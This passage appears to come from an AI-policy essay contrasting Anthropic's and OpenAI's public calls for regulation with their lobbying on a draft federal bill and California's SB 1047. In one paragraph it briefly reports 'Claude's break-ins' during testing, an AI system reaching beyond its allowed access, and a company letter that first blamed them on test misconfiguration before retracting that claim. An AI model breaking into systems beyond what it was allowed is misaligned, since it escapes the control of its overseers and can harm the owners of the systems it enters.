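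The draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress is hard to reconcile with that essay. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous AI, and make it enormously difficult for the federal executive to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought parts of the draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act, but wasn't sure it was better than no bill, because of the state laws it would replace. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, Anthropic publicly asked for a power to block models while promoting a version that officials could rarely use.

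Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. Anthropic later retracted that claim, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. A draft bill shows what a company was prepared to offer, but it may not fully reflect what the company wants because it may contain compromises meant to win votes.

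OpenAI's record has a similar gap. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom later vetoed, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI may sincerely prefer one national law to 50 state laws, but Congress had passed no such law, so in practice the company was opposing the only strong rules on offer.

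The industry has since pressed Congress to override state AI laws. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, published in October 2025, Shakeel Hashim suggested a narrower bargain, in which federal rules on the most capable models would replace state rules on the same issues and leave other state laws in place. A laboratory that wants consistent safety rules should accept that exchange, so its support for a bill that also cancels state laws on other subjects would suggest that it mainly wants fewer rules.
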